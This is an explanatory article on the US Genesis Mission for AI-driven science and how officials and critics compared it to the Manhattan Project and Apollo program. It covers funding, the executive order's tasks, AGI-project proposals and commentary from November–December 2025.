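# The Genesis Mission's Comparison to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program

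## The Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and earlier calls to repeat them

The Genesis Mission is a US government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order assigns the work to the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. DOE must build the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), a system of computers, data, AI models and automated laboratories, and use it to work on a list of scientific and technical problems, the national challenges. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that the list had grown from 26 problems to 33 by the first anniversary, and gives the overall aim as doubling American scientific productivity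 and impact within a decade. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the program within DOE, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has "general leadership" of it across the government, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* reported. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads the mission, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Trump's order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and officials have also compared it to the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon.

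### The bomb and the Moon landing

Other programs have been compared to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program before. In 2009, some policymakers wanted a similarly concentrated push on energy research. Deborah Stine (2009) compared the two projects with federal energy technology programs in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service.

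The Manhattan Project grew out of a fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a small committee on uranium that achieved little. Roosevelt gave the bomb tentative approval in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work under General Leslie Groves, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium production at Hanford, Washington. The project clearly met its goal when the first device exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, 31 months after Roosevelt's final approval. The United States dropped two more bombs on Japan in August.

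Companies did much of the construction, but the government was the only customer and kept the bombs. In 1946 Congress set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to manage atomic work. The project's facilities later passed to another agency and then to DOE. Several of the national laboratories that now work on Genesis began as Manhattan Project facilities, so part of the comparison is institutional history.

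Congress had almost no say in funding the Manhattan Project. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes Vannevar Bush, the scientist and administrator who advised Roosevelt, warning that a public defense of the budget would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from special funds that Roosevelt could spend as he chose. When members of Congress asked what was absorbing so many workers and materials, the War Department turned them away; one representative threatened to raise the matter on the House floor before backing down. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the department what Stine calls essentially a blank check. Groves and others held that these leaders knew nothing about the project, while Wellerstein describes a small group of politicians who were told the secret so that they would approve the requests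 and keep their colleagues quiet. In both accounts, Congress never openly debated the funding.

Apollo was a public program from the start. NASA, a civilian agency created in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, directed it. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. NASA's five official goals included scientific exploration and "preeminence in space", but the most important was to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969, and five more landings followed by the end of 1972. The government was again the customer for the technology. Because Apollo was public, it faced criticism that the bomb project did not. Wellerstein points out that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda.

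### What they cost, and why the energy programs did less well

Stine gives these figures, with the energy research that DOE and its predecessors paid for after the 1973 oil embargo alongside:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy technology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total, in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | not given |
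| Total, in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Yearly average, in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion ($7 billion in 1975–1980) |
| Peak year | 1946 | 1966 | 1980 |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in its peak year. The Manhattan Project's peak year is less certain, so it is safer to treat its peak shares as approximate. A graph in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, which Wellerstein drew from the project's own history, shows staff and spending both peaking around 1944 and falling fast after the autumn of 1945.

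Very little of the Manhattan Project's money went to science in the usual sense. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material, received about 80% of it, and Los Alamos received 4%. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar built on this point in his Scientific American article *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, arguing that physicists had settled the essentials of fission theory by about the summer of 1942 and that the rest was mostly engineering, chemistry and project management. He thinks the same of Apollo. On this view, both programs are poor models for research meant to discover something new about nature, and such research is a large part of Genesis's purpose.

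The energy programs are the more awkward precedent because the agency that ran them now runs Genesis. They too responded to a crisis, and President Jimmy Carter said in 1977 that the effort would be the "moral equivalent of war". Average yearly spending in the second half of the 1970s matched Apollo's but was only a quarter as large as a share of the economy, so money may partly explain the weaker results. Stine gives more weight to two other differences. The bomb and Moon programs each turned a threat into one concrete goal, whereas energy research had to diversify energy sources, produce commercially viable technology and protect the environment, and these goals sometimes conflicted. The government was also the buyer of bombs and Moon rockets, while the new energy technology depended on private firms and households, which would buy it only at an acceptable price.

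The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress founded in 1980 to back large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withheld its support. Funding for most of DOE's energy research shrank along with the price of oil. Despite that experience, a January 2009 bill titled New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence set seven separate technical targets, from cheap biofuel to nuclear fusion. The House rejected it as an amendment that June by 256 votes to 172. Stine's comparison covers only three cases, which differ in many ways, so it cannot prove that goals and customers decided the outcome. It is still sensible to ask about both in any program presented as a successor to the Manhattan Project or Apollo, including Genesis, which has 33 challenges and many private partners.

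### Two criticisms of the habit

By 2013 Wellerstein was finding a call for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for causes that included cancer, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that the phrase was rare during the Cold War and became increasingly common after the Soviet Union fell. He complains that people who use the phrase mean only a big government investment and forget what the project was like.

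In his telling, secrecy shaped everything else about the project. It removed accountability to Congress and hid the cost overruns. Bush had estimated $400 million in December 1942, and the final bill was about $2 billion. (Stine cites an original estimate of about $148 million, though only for 1942 to 1944.) Secrecy also hid a change of purpose. Scientists had urged the work on as a deterrent against a German bomb, but as the investment grew, officials came to assume that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. When a group of Chicago scientists tried to open a discussion of the shift, the people in charge did not take them seriously. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union penetrated the project deeply.

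Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb had seemed. He suggests the Human Genome Project as a better model for joint work among government laboratories, universities and companies, describing it as a long collaboration that mainly produced new tools and methods for later research. Genesis's goals are closer to that model than to the bomb project. But much of his argument is against secret programs, so it applies less to Genesis, which publishes its list of problems and invites applications.

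Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, took on the AI version of the comparison in 2019. They had in mind mainly calls for a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their five differences are these:

1. The hard science was finished before the bomb project started. Physicists already understood fission, while nobody yet understands the principles behind intelligence.
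2. The bomb was a tightly constrained technical problem. Engineers had to separate one uranium isotope from another, make enough plutonium and get it to detonate, and after the first test everyone knew that they had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI.
3. Refugees from Central Europe and wartime mobilization brought the leading experts together behind one goal, which the military enforced. AI specialists are scattered among companies that answer to profit.
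4. The investment was without precedent: $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 money, for a single project. Governments rarely find such sums in peacetime. Congress canceled a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion.
5. Fear of Hitler gave the work an urgency that worries about AI do not match.

The one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI concerns what happens after the technology works. The project succeeded at producing the bomb but did much worse at managing the consequences. In the Franck Report, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race, but the authorities used the bomb as they saw fit. Martin and Halina expect the builders of AI to have just as little control over its use. They think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI. Private firms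 built the grid piecemeal amid disputes over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

The first of these differences is weaker than it looked in 2019. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. The paper describes scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power. Engineers can use these laws to plan a large build without a theory of intelligence. The paper also reports that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, and that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. The third difference has held up better, since the money and the experts are still spread over rival firms.

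### Calls for a government AGI project

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks in its title how anyone could tell when AGI is a "Manhattan Project" away, that is, when the science is close enough for a crash program to make sense. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This would be fully state-led AI development, in which the government sets the goal, pays for the work, and owns or directs the resulting AI systems.

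Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects Washington to act as it did on the bomb, when it launched a full-scale effort after years of slow committee work, once most of the relevant scientists thought a weapon was near. For AI, the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. He also thinks there is no acceptable alternative. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be a decisive military technology. He does not think a chief executive should command it or that a startup could keep a hostile state from stealing it. Competing companies might also race through the most dangerous stage, when someone would need the authority to order a delay.

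The project Aschenbrenner imagines differs in some respects from the Manhattan Project. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture among the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, and he concedes that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He wants Congress to know about the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. A few hundred researchers would still move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Most of his reasons for government control assume that a government project could handle the safety decisions well, which is a weakness in his argument because he admits he is not confident that it would. He is confident only that leaving those decisions to startups would be worse.

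Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX Rating" for items in the AI supply chain, a defense designation that puts such orders ahead of other customers' orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the recommendation is in practice a plan to buy from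 industry at high priority. It doesn't specify a budget, an agency to run the program or who would own the AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues replied to the commission in March 2025. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, whose declared aim is a lasting monopoly on superintelligence. Satellites would find it easily. They argue that the project would threaten China's survival whether the Americans lost control of their system, endangering everyone, or kept control, leaving China at their mercy. China would therefore have every reason to stop the project before it finished.

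"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states already have the means to stop a rival's AI project. They could start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Burying the data centers would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

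History only partly supports this argument. Stalin's spies got deep into the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union was then an ally and used what it learned to catch up. The argument's better precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not go through with it. The argument also holds only if rivals believe that superintelligence is close and that whoever gets it first will dominate, and if they can tell from outside how far a project has come. A company that came close enough to superintelligence would be as tempting a target as a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that adversaries may turn to espionage and cyberattacks, and treats this as a reason to spend heavily on securing model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) and to plan crisis diplomacy in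 advance.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use AI to strengthen their economies, and they ask rival powers to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, with the help of inspections. A program that applies AI to fusion or new materials seems to be an acceptable use. But the government running it would have to convince rivals of that, and comparing the program to the building of the atomic bomb makes this harder.

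## The comparison in official words, February to November 2025

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI a new Manhattan Project nine months before the Genesis Mission existed. He was referring to the international race to lead in AI, and he named no government program to run such a project.

### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

On February 24, 2025, three weeks into the job, Wright stood outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos and told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* quotes him adding that it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second". He expected AI to matter in defense, economics and science. The next day he visited Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*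 (2025) includes a statement in which he recalled the Manhattan Project and called on the country's "brilliant minds" to "win the next race: AI".

He went further at Oak Ridge on February 28, saying "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," according to the Tennessee public radio station WPLN. He said China was now the adversary and that without bold moves by American innovators and builders "we will lose Manhattan Project 2." Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, joined him at the news conference.

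The occasion was a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" held by OpenAI and nine national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes more than 1,000 scientists spending the day trying out leading AI models on research problems, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* lists Anthropic as a participant too. This was AI for science, much as Genesis would later present it, and Brockman spoke about it in those terms. Wright called the session an important step, but he wanted to win "the global AI race". He said the government's job was to "help enable the industry to run fast and hard", a more modest role than General Groves had in building the bomb.

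Wright kept using the comparison through the spring and summer, often in connection with electricity and land. At a DOE energy conference in March, he called AI "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" and compared the importance of the AI arms race to the wartime push for atomic weapons. He also said he hated the term "AI arms race" because AI could help drug discovery and science in every country, The Washington Times (2025) reported. WPLN reported that he used the term himself at Oak Ridge. On April 3, DOE asked developers for ideas about putting data centers on its land. In its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), Wright said the "global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan project". He said "This is Manhattan Project 2" in a video on X, quoted in Daily Kos' *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*.

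On July 15, Wright posted on X, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported the post alongside Trump's announcement that day of $92 billion in private data center and energy investments. On July 24, the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for private data centers, including the Oak Ridge Reservation. In the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Wright said this would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

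In all these statements, the "project" was work that companies were largely doing already, while DOE supplied land, help with power, and its laboratories. Wright's comparison could really only be about the stakes, because a race among companies and countries doesn't have the single customer and single commander that the Manhattan Project had.

DOE's chief of staff, Carl Coe, applied the comparison to Genesis on November 19, at an energy conference in Knoxville. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plans ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost US AI Development* (2025) reported that he said the administration considered the coming AI race as important as the Manhattan Project or the space race, and that "We see the Genesis Mission as equivalent". According to Biefeldt's *DOE Chief of Staff predicts more money will flow into Oak Ridge* (2025), Coe also described a more modest aim at the event, which was to create public-private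 partnerships and get businesses "off the sidelines". He suggested that the government would act more as a facilitator than an implementer.

### What officials said at the launch

Trump signed the order five days later. The order makes the comparison in one sentence, which states that the country's challenges "require a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The rest of the sentence describes the project's part in winning World War II and in the founding of DOE and its laboratories.

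The order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project only in how urgent and ambitious the effort should be. It doesn't compare their cost, staff, secrecy or government control, and it doesn't mention Apollo.

The Apollo comparison came from the White House's publicity. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* describes the mission as "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" and does not mention the Manhattan Project. Kratsios called Genesis the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's moonshot* took its headline from that line. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that on Fox News the same day, Kratsios changed "resources" to "scientific apparatus".

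In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Wright said that "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission" the nation's brightest minds and industries had answered the call, and that the country was calling on them again. He had said nearly the same thing in Albuquerque about the AI race. The release also ties the mission to actual nuclear weapons work, a link to the Manhattan Project that the speeches mostly left out. DOE plans to use AI to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, and Brandon Williams, who runs DOE's nuclear weapons agency, promised that the mission would strengthen the American deterrent.

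Some news reports overstated the order's claim. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) said Trump compared the mission's "scope" to the Manhattan Project. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race* used "scope" in the headline and "scale" in the text. McKenzie's article for the American Institute of Physics ran under a line saying officials had compared the effort "in scale" to both programs. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* quoted "urgency and ambition" correctly but applied the words to the global AI race instead of the national effort. The confusion was partly understandable because Kratsios's Apollo comparison, which came out the same day, was about size. Still, a reader could easily have concluded that the order contained a promise by Trump of something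 as large as the Manhattan Project, which it did not.

### What the order requires

The central task is the Platform, which DOE must equip with AI models trained for particular fields of science and with AI agents to explore designs and evaluate experiments. Agents are programs that can carry out several steps of work on their own. Officials describe the system as "closed-loop", meaning that AI helps design an experiment, an automated laboratory runs it, and the results feed back into the AI.

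| Time after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | DOE lists at least 20 national challenges; Kratsios then has 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | DOE identifies the computing, storage and networks available, including from companies |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | DOE chooses the first data and models and plans how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
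| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | DOE reviews the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | DOE seeks to show the Platform working, in an initial form, on at least one challenge |
| One year, then yearly | November 24, 2026 | The energy secretary reports to the president on progress |

Most of this is planning. Only the 270-day deadline calls for a working result, and its wording is "seek to demonstrate". In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) add that the order gives specific actions only to DOE, so other agencies' cooperation is more of an aspiration.

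Companies have a large role in the mission. DOE must write standard agreements for research with outside partners, rules for vetting those partners, and policies on who owns and can sell what the mission produces. The order leaves the content of those policies to DOE, so it was still undecided at the launch whether the government would own the resulting AI systems, as it had owned the bombs. Scientific American reported that DOE had already listed Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and Google as collaborators but had not made clear what each would contribute.

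The yearly report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office. It must cover the state of the Platform, its users, the research results and the partnerships, and it can also include requests for new legal powers.

### Money and legal force

An executive order is a written directive that a president uses to shape policy, mainly by instructing federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the Congressional Research Service, that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, but that the power is considered an inherent part of the office. Under Justice Robert Jackson's test, which the National Constitution Center summarizes, a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, even by implication, and weakest when the action defies Congress's expressed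 wishes. Between the two is a "Zone of Twilight" where both the president and Congress may have authority. The Genesis order mostly tells DOE to reorganize laboratories, computers and data that it already runs, so its legal footing is probably secure.

Trump couldn't use the order to pay for the mission, because money can leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law (Congressional Research Service, *The Executive Budget Process*). The order therefore uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, for the 270-day demonstration, the expanded list of challenges, other agencies' use of the Platform, the plan for bringing in their data, the prizes and funding competitions, and the fellowships. A general clause near the end puts the whole order under the same condition. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the order gives Congress no formal role, even though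 the program can't grow very far without congressional support. Roosevelt could start the bomb project with special funds that he controlled, but Trump's order draws on no similar funds.

Officials told reporters that Congress had already funded the work in the tax and spending law of July 2025, according to *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025). Sokhansanj and Arnold identify a section of that law as a likely source. It gives DOE $150 million through September 2026 to organize scientific data and build AI models with industry. Apollo received about 20 times as much in its peak year alone, before any adjustment for inflation. Kratsios's claim about the largest marshaling of resources can therefore be true only if those resources include staff, laboratories and computers that DOE already had. One official on the launch call expected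 to invest "increasing amounts" in future with partners and Congress, as Newswav reported, so the administration knew it would have to ask for more.

### The officials' case

The argument for the program doesn't depend much on history, and parts of it are strong. It begins with research productivity. The administration argued in a White House fact sheet that scientific progress had stalled since the 1990s even though research budgets had soared, that new drug approvals had fallen, and that it took more researchers to get the same results. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the general point that spending and the number of researchers are growing faster than breakthroughs worldwide.

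Nobody is sure why. CSIS mentions the theory that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, so the remaining ones need more expensive instruments and more elaborate work. AI could help a lot with that. CSIS describes a robotic laboratory that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. But CSIS also reports the view that rigid boundaries between disciplines push scientists into narrow problems. A faster laboratory would help less with those boundaries, though a shared platform might help somewhat.

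DOE also has resources that AI companies mostly lack. The order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection, built up over decades, and officials said on the launch call that the laboratories had the world's three fastest supercomputers. The laboratories also have roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, along with instruments that can test a model's predictions. Wright planned to "pivot" private AI tools from language and business toward science and engineering by giving them this data. This is a sensible division of labor, since companies have the best general models and far more money for computing, while the government has experimental results that companies can't simply download.

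Darío Gil, the mission's director, made the fullest version of the case in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025), four days after the launch. He called Genesis "reminiscent of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programs" but explained why it could not work like the Manhattan Project, which the government had directed alone and in secret. Today the private sector carries out two-thirds of the country's $1 trillion in yearly research and development, and companies plan more than $2 trillion of American computing and data center investment over five years. Gil therefore called partnership the "only path to success". In an op-ed in *Science* that McKenzie quotes, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler also wanted scientists who use AI to open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny, whereas wartime Los Alamos kept its research secret.

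Gil wrote that the threat of the war had made the bomb project urgent, and that the speed of the computing revolution and China would do the same for Genesis. He told staff to act as if their lives depended on the work, "because they do". CSIS agrees that China is keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in publications, research facilities, training and AI for discovery. That is a good reason to hurry, though a slow loss of scientific leadership is a different kind of danger from a Nazi bomb.

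DOE aimed to double the productivity of American science in ten years, and Gil wanted the national laboratories to do so in five. Those targets require growth of about 7% and 15% a year. That is ambitious for a system that officials described as stalled, but modest next to Kratsios's prediction that discoveries would take "days or even hours" instead of years. (The fact sheet said weeks or months.) The doubling target does not appear in the order, and neither DOE's release nor Gil's letter explained how to measure productivity or what the starting level was. DOE would have to choose a measure before it could tell whether it had met its goal, whereas Apollo's planners had a clear test in the Moon landing.

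## How commentators judged the comparison, November and December 2025

Most commentators who discussed the comparison in the weeks after the order thought it was wrong, but for different reasons. Some thought the government was too weak to run another Manhattan Project, while others objected that it was running one. Both readings were possible because the order left funding, ownership terms and the companies' duties to be decided later.

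### One bomb, or a technology that keeps changing

Li Yan made the fullest argument about the technology itself. Li directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li wrote that the bomb project succeeded by concentrating resources on specific physical and engineering problems until it achieved one breakthrough. Li argued that AI, by contrast, advances through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and is valuable because it spreads through the whole economy. Li took the progress of Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, despite American limits on chip exports, to suggest that adding computing power is not the only way forward. Li therefore thought a central national platform was a poor fit for AI and called the Manhattan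 label "little more than a political rallying point".

This makes the bomb project sound simpler than it was. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its first design for a plutonium weapon would not work and had to reorganize around a different one, and Oak Ridge used several methods of separating uranium. The bomb also did not stay in one country for long, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Li's point about how the work ends is stronger, because no single test could settle whether AI has doubled the productivity of American science. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* also raises a related objection, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26.

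The best reply to Li is that the order compared only urgency and ambition, and building software can be as urgent as building a bomb. Li also overstates the Platform's scope by describing it as an attempt to control the whole course of AI discovery. DOE is supposed to offer researchers shared computers, data and models, and companies and universities remain free to develop AI elsewhere.

Li supports much of the mission's substance, agreeing that governments have to fund long-term basic research that companies avoid. The remaining doubts are practical and would apply whatever the mission was compared to. The administration has cut federal research funding, and Trump's time in office is short for a program that needs steady money. AI training and automated experiments would strain an aging power grid before they helped to fix it. Agencies, universities and technology companies may also refuse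 to share their best data and intellectual property. Li's claim that the order admits American science lags behind China's is mistaken. Li also writes that the order names no country, and the administration's complaint was that American science had slowed down compared with its own past.

### Owner or tenant

In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article for the South China Morning Post, Zhang Zhipeng (2025) compares ownership and control in the two projects. In the 1940s companies such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb, but the government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. In Zhang's view, Genesis reverses this relationship, and America has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". He imagines Washington standing in line like any other customer for technology it doesn't own or even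 understand.

Zhang cites three parts of the order. It calls for access to proprietary data, directs DOE to write policies on who will own and sell the results, and repeats that everything depends on available appropriations. In his view, this last condition makes the mission an unfunded mandate.

The first of these is a misreading. Zhang writes that the order requires the energy secretary to "secure access" to proprietary data, as if that meant obtaining it. According to the passage, which Lockwood reproduces in notes on the order, the Platform will provide "secure access to appropriate datasets, including proprietary, federally curated, and open scientific datasets". "Secure" here means protected, and company data is only one of the categories. The companies are mainly attracted by the government's own data.

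The unfunded mandate charge is mostly fair, although Congress had already voted $150 million for closely related work. The point about patents is fair too, but the change dates back to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which generally lets universities and small firms keep the patents on federally funded inventions. The order doesn't specify how far DOE will go in letting some of the largest companies in the world do the same.

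The Department of Energy owns 17 laboratories, some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental results, so "tenant" is the wrong word for it. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar who once worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, made this point to Scientific American: "It has labs, it has computers". Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories for the government, as they did Hanford and Los Alamos during the war.

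Zhang's description does fit the general-purpose AI models, which the companies own, and it may come to fit more of the computing. The South China Morning Post noted alongside his article that Amazon had pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers. DOE's entire 2025 budget was $51 billion. Gil and Moler suggested in their *Science* op-ed, which McKenzie quotes, that public and private partners could invest jointly in computing infrastructure.

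Free-market critics had the opposite worry. *The Genesis Blunder*, a commentary from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank in Washington, insists that "this IS the Manhattan Project", meaning a government-centric, top-down and almost military program. It predicts that federal officials will issue orders, allocate capital and micromanage decisions, in imitation of China, even though private companies had put the United States in the lead. A scholar in Beijing also warns against central direction of AI.

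The order gives officials much less power than this. It directs DOE, and companies take part by signing agreements. The writer also says DOE has "accomplished essentially nothing in a half-century", which is hard to reconcile with the fusion experiment at Lawrence Livermore that recently produced more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel.

In an Alexander Hamilton Society article, a writer who wants the United States to win a race to AGI complains that Genesis involves too little industry, calling it a government-lab scientific platform with no way to bring in the private sector's scale. Genesis can hardly be a takeover of industry, a surrender to industry and a project that leaves industry out all at once. The order's partnership section is vague enough that each critic could read their own fears into it.

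### War, consent and the genome project

CAFE, a media company that covers law and politics, published *Is America Really at War over AI?* in the week of the order. The essayist found it telling that Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb, rather than to Apollo, the Human Genome Project or the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program to map the brain. A wartime comparison implies that extraordinary measures are justified, but the United States has not declared war on China or called Chinese AI an existential military threat. Roosevelt hid the cost of the bomb from most of Congress during a declared war, and the essayist sees no such excuse for secrecy now.

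The point about Apollo applies to the order but not to the whole launch, since the White House, Wright and Gil all mentioned the Moon program. The order also gives an innocent reason for mentioning the bomb, which is that DOE and its laboratories grew out of it. But Scientific American later reported that seven of the first 26 national challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, so a weapons comparison is literal for that part of the program.

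The constitutional argument is about whether a president can create something he likens to the Manhattan Project by redirecting existing budgets, or whether a program so large and new needs a vote in Congress. Large science programs usually go through Congress. James Wyngaarden, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), testified about the genome project in 1987, and Congress agreed to pay for it. The 21st Century Cures Act gave the BRAIN Initiative major funding. Genesis began with a presidential order containing the phrase "subject to available appropriations", which the essayist calls a "constitutional fig leaf".

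But both precedents had earlier starts in the executive branch. DOE started its own genome program in 1986, before Wyngaarden's testimony, and President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013, three years before the Cures Act. Presidents and agencies often begin such programs and then ask Congress to expand them. The order's funding caveat also has real force, because DOE can't build much of what the order describes unless Congress votes the money.

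On December 10 the House science committee questioned Gil in a public hearing, which is more public scrutiny than the wartime Congress gave the bomb. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (2025) backed the mission and warned against ceding scientific leadership to "the Chinese Communist Party". *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission* (2025), from the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, objected to holding the hearing at all before Wright had appeared. Her colleague Deborah Ross accepted that Genesis could double research productivity within a decade, MeriTalk reported, but Democrats also pressed Gil on energy costs and data privacy. The hearing did not include a vote on the mission, so the essayist's question about authorization remains open.

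Wellerstein had already suggested the Human Genome Project in 2013 as a better model than the Manhattan Project. DOE and NIH led the American part of it from 1990 to 2003. The participating laboratories agreed in 1996 to publish new DNA sequences within about a day, and they kept doing so after a private company, Celera, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first. Genesis therefore has a tested precedent for deciding who may use its results. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because raising scientific productivity has no endpoint comparable to a complete genome sequence. Choosing it would also have signaled a different attitude toward rivals, since Chinese scientists sequenced part of the genome as members of the project.

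### Industrial policy under another name

The CAFE essayist's larger charge is that Genesis is "industrial policy with national security branding". The government selects partners, gives them access to federal data and infrastructure, and settles the commercial terms later, so the public bears the cost before anyone knows who will profit. Days before the Genesis order, a draft of a separate order emerged that would have the attorney general challenge state AI laws. The essayist worries that the favored companies would receive federal resources while states lost the power to hold them accountable.

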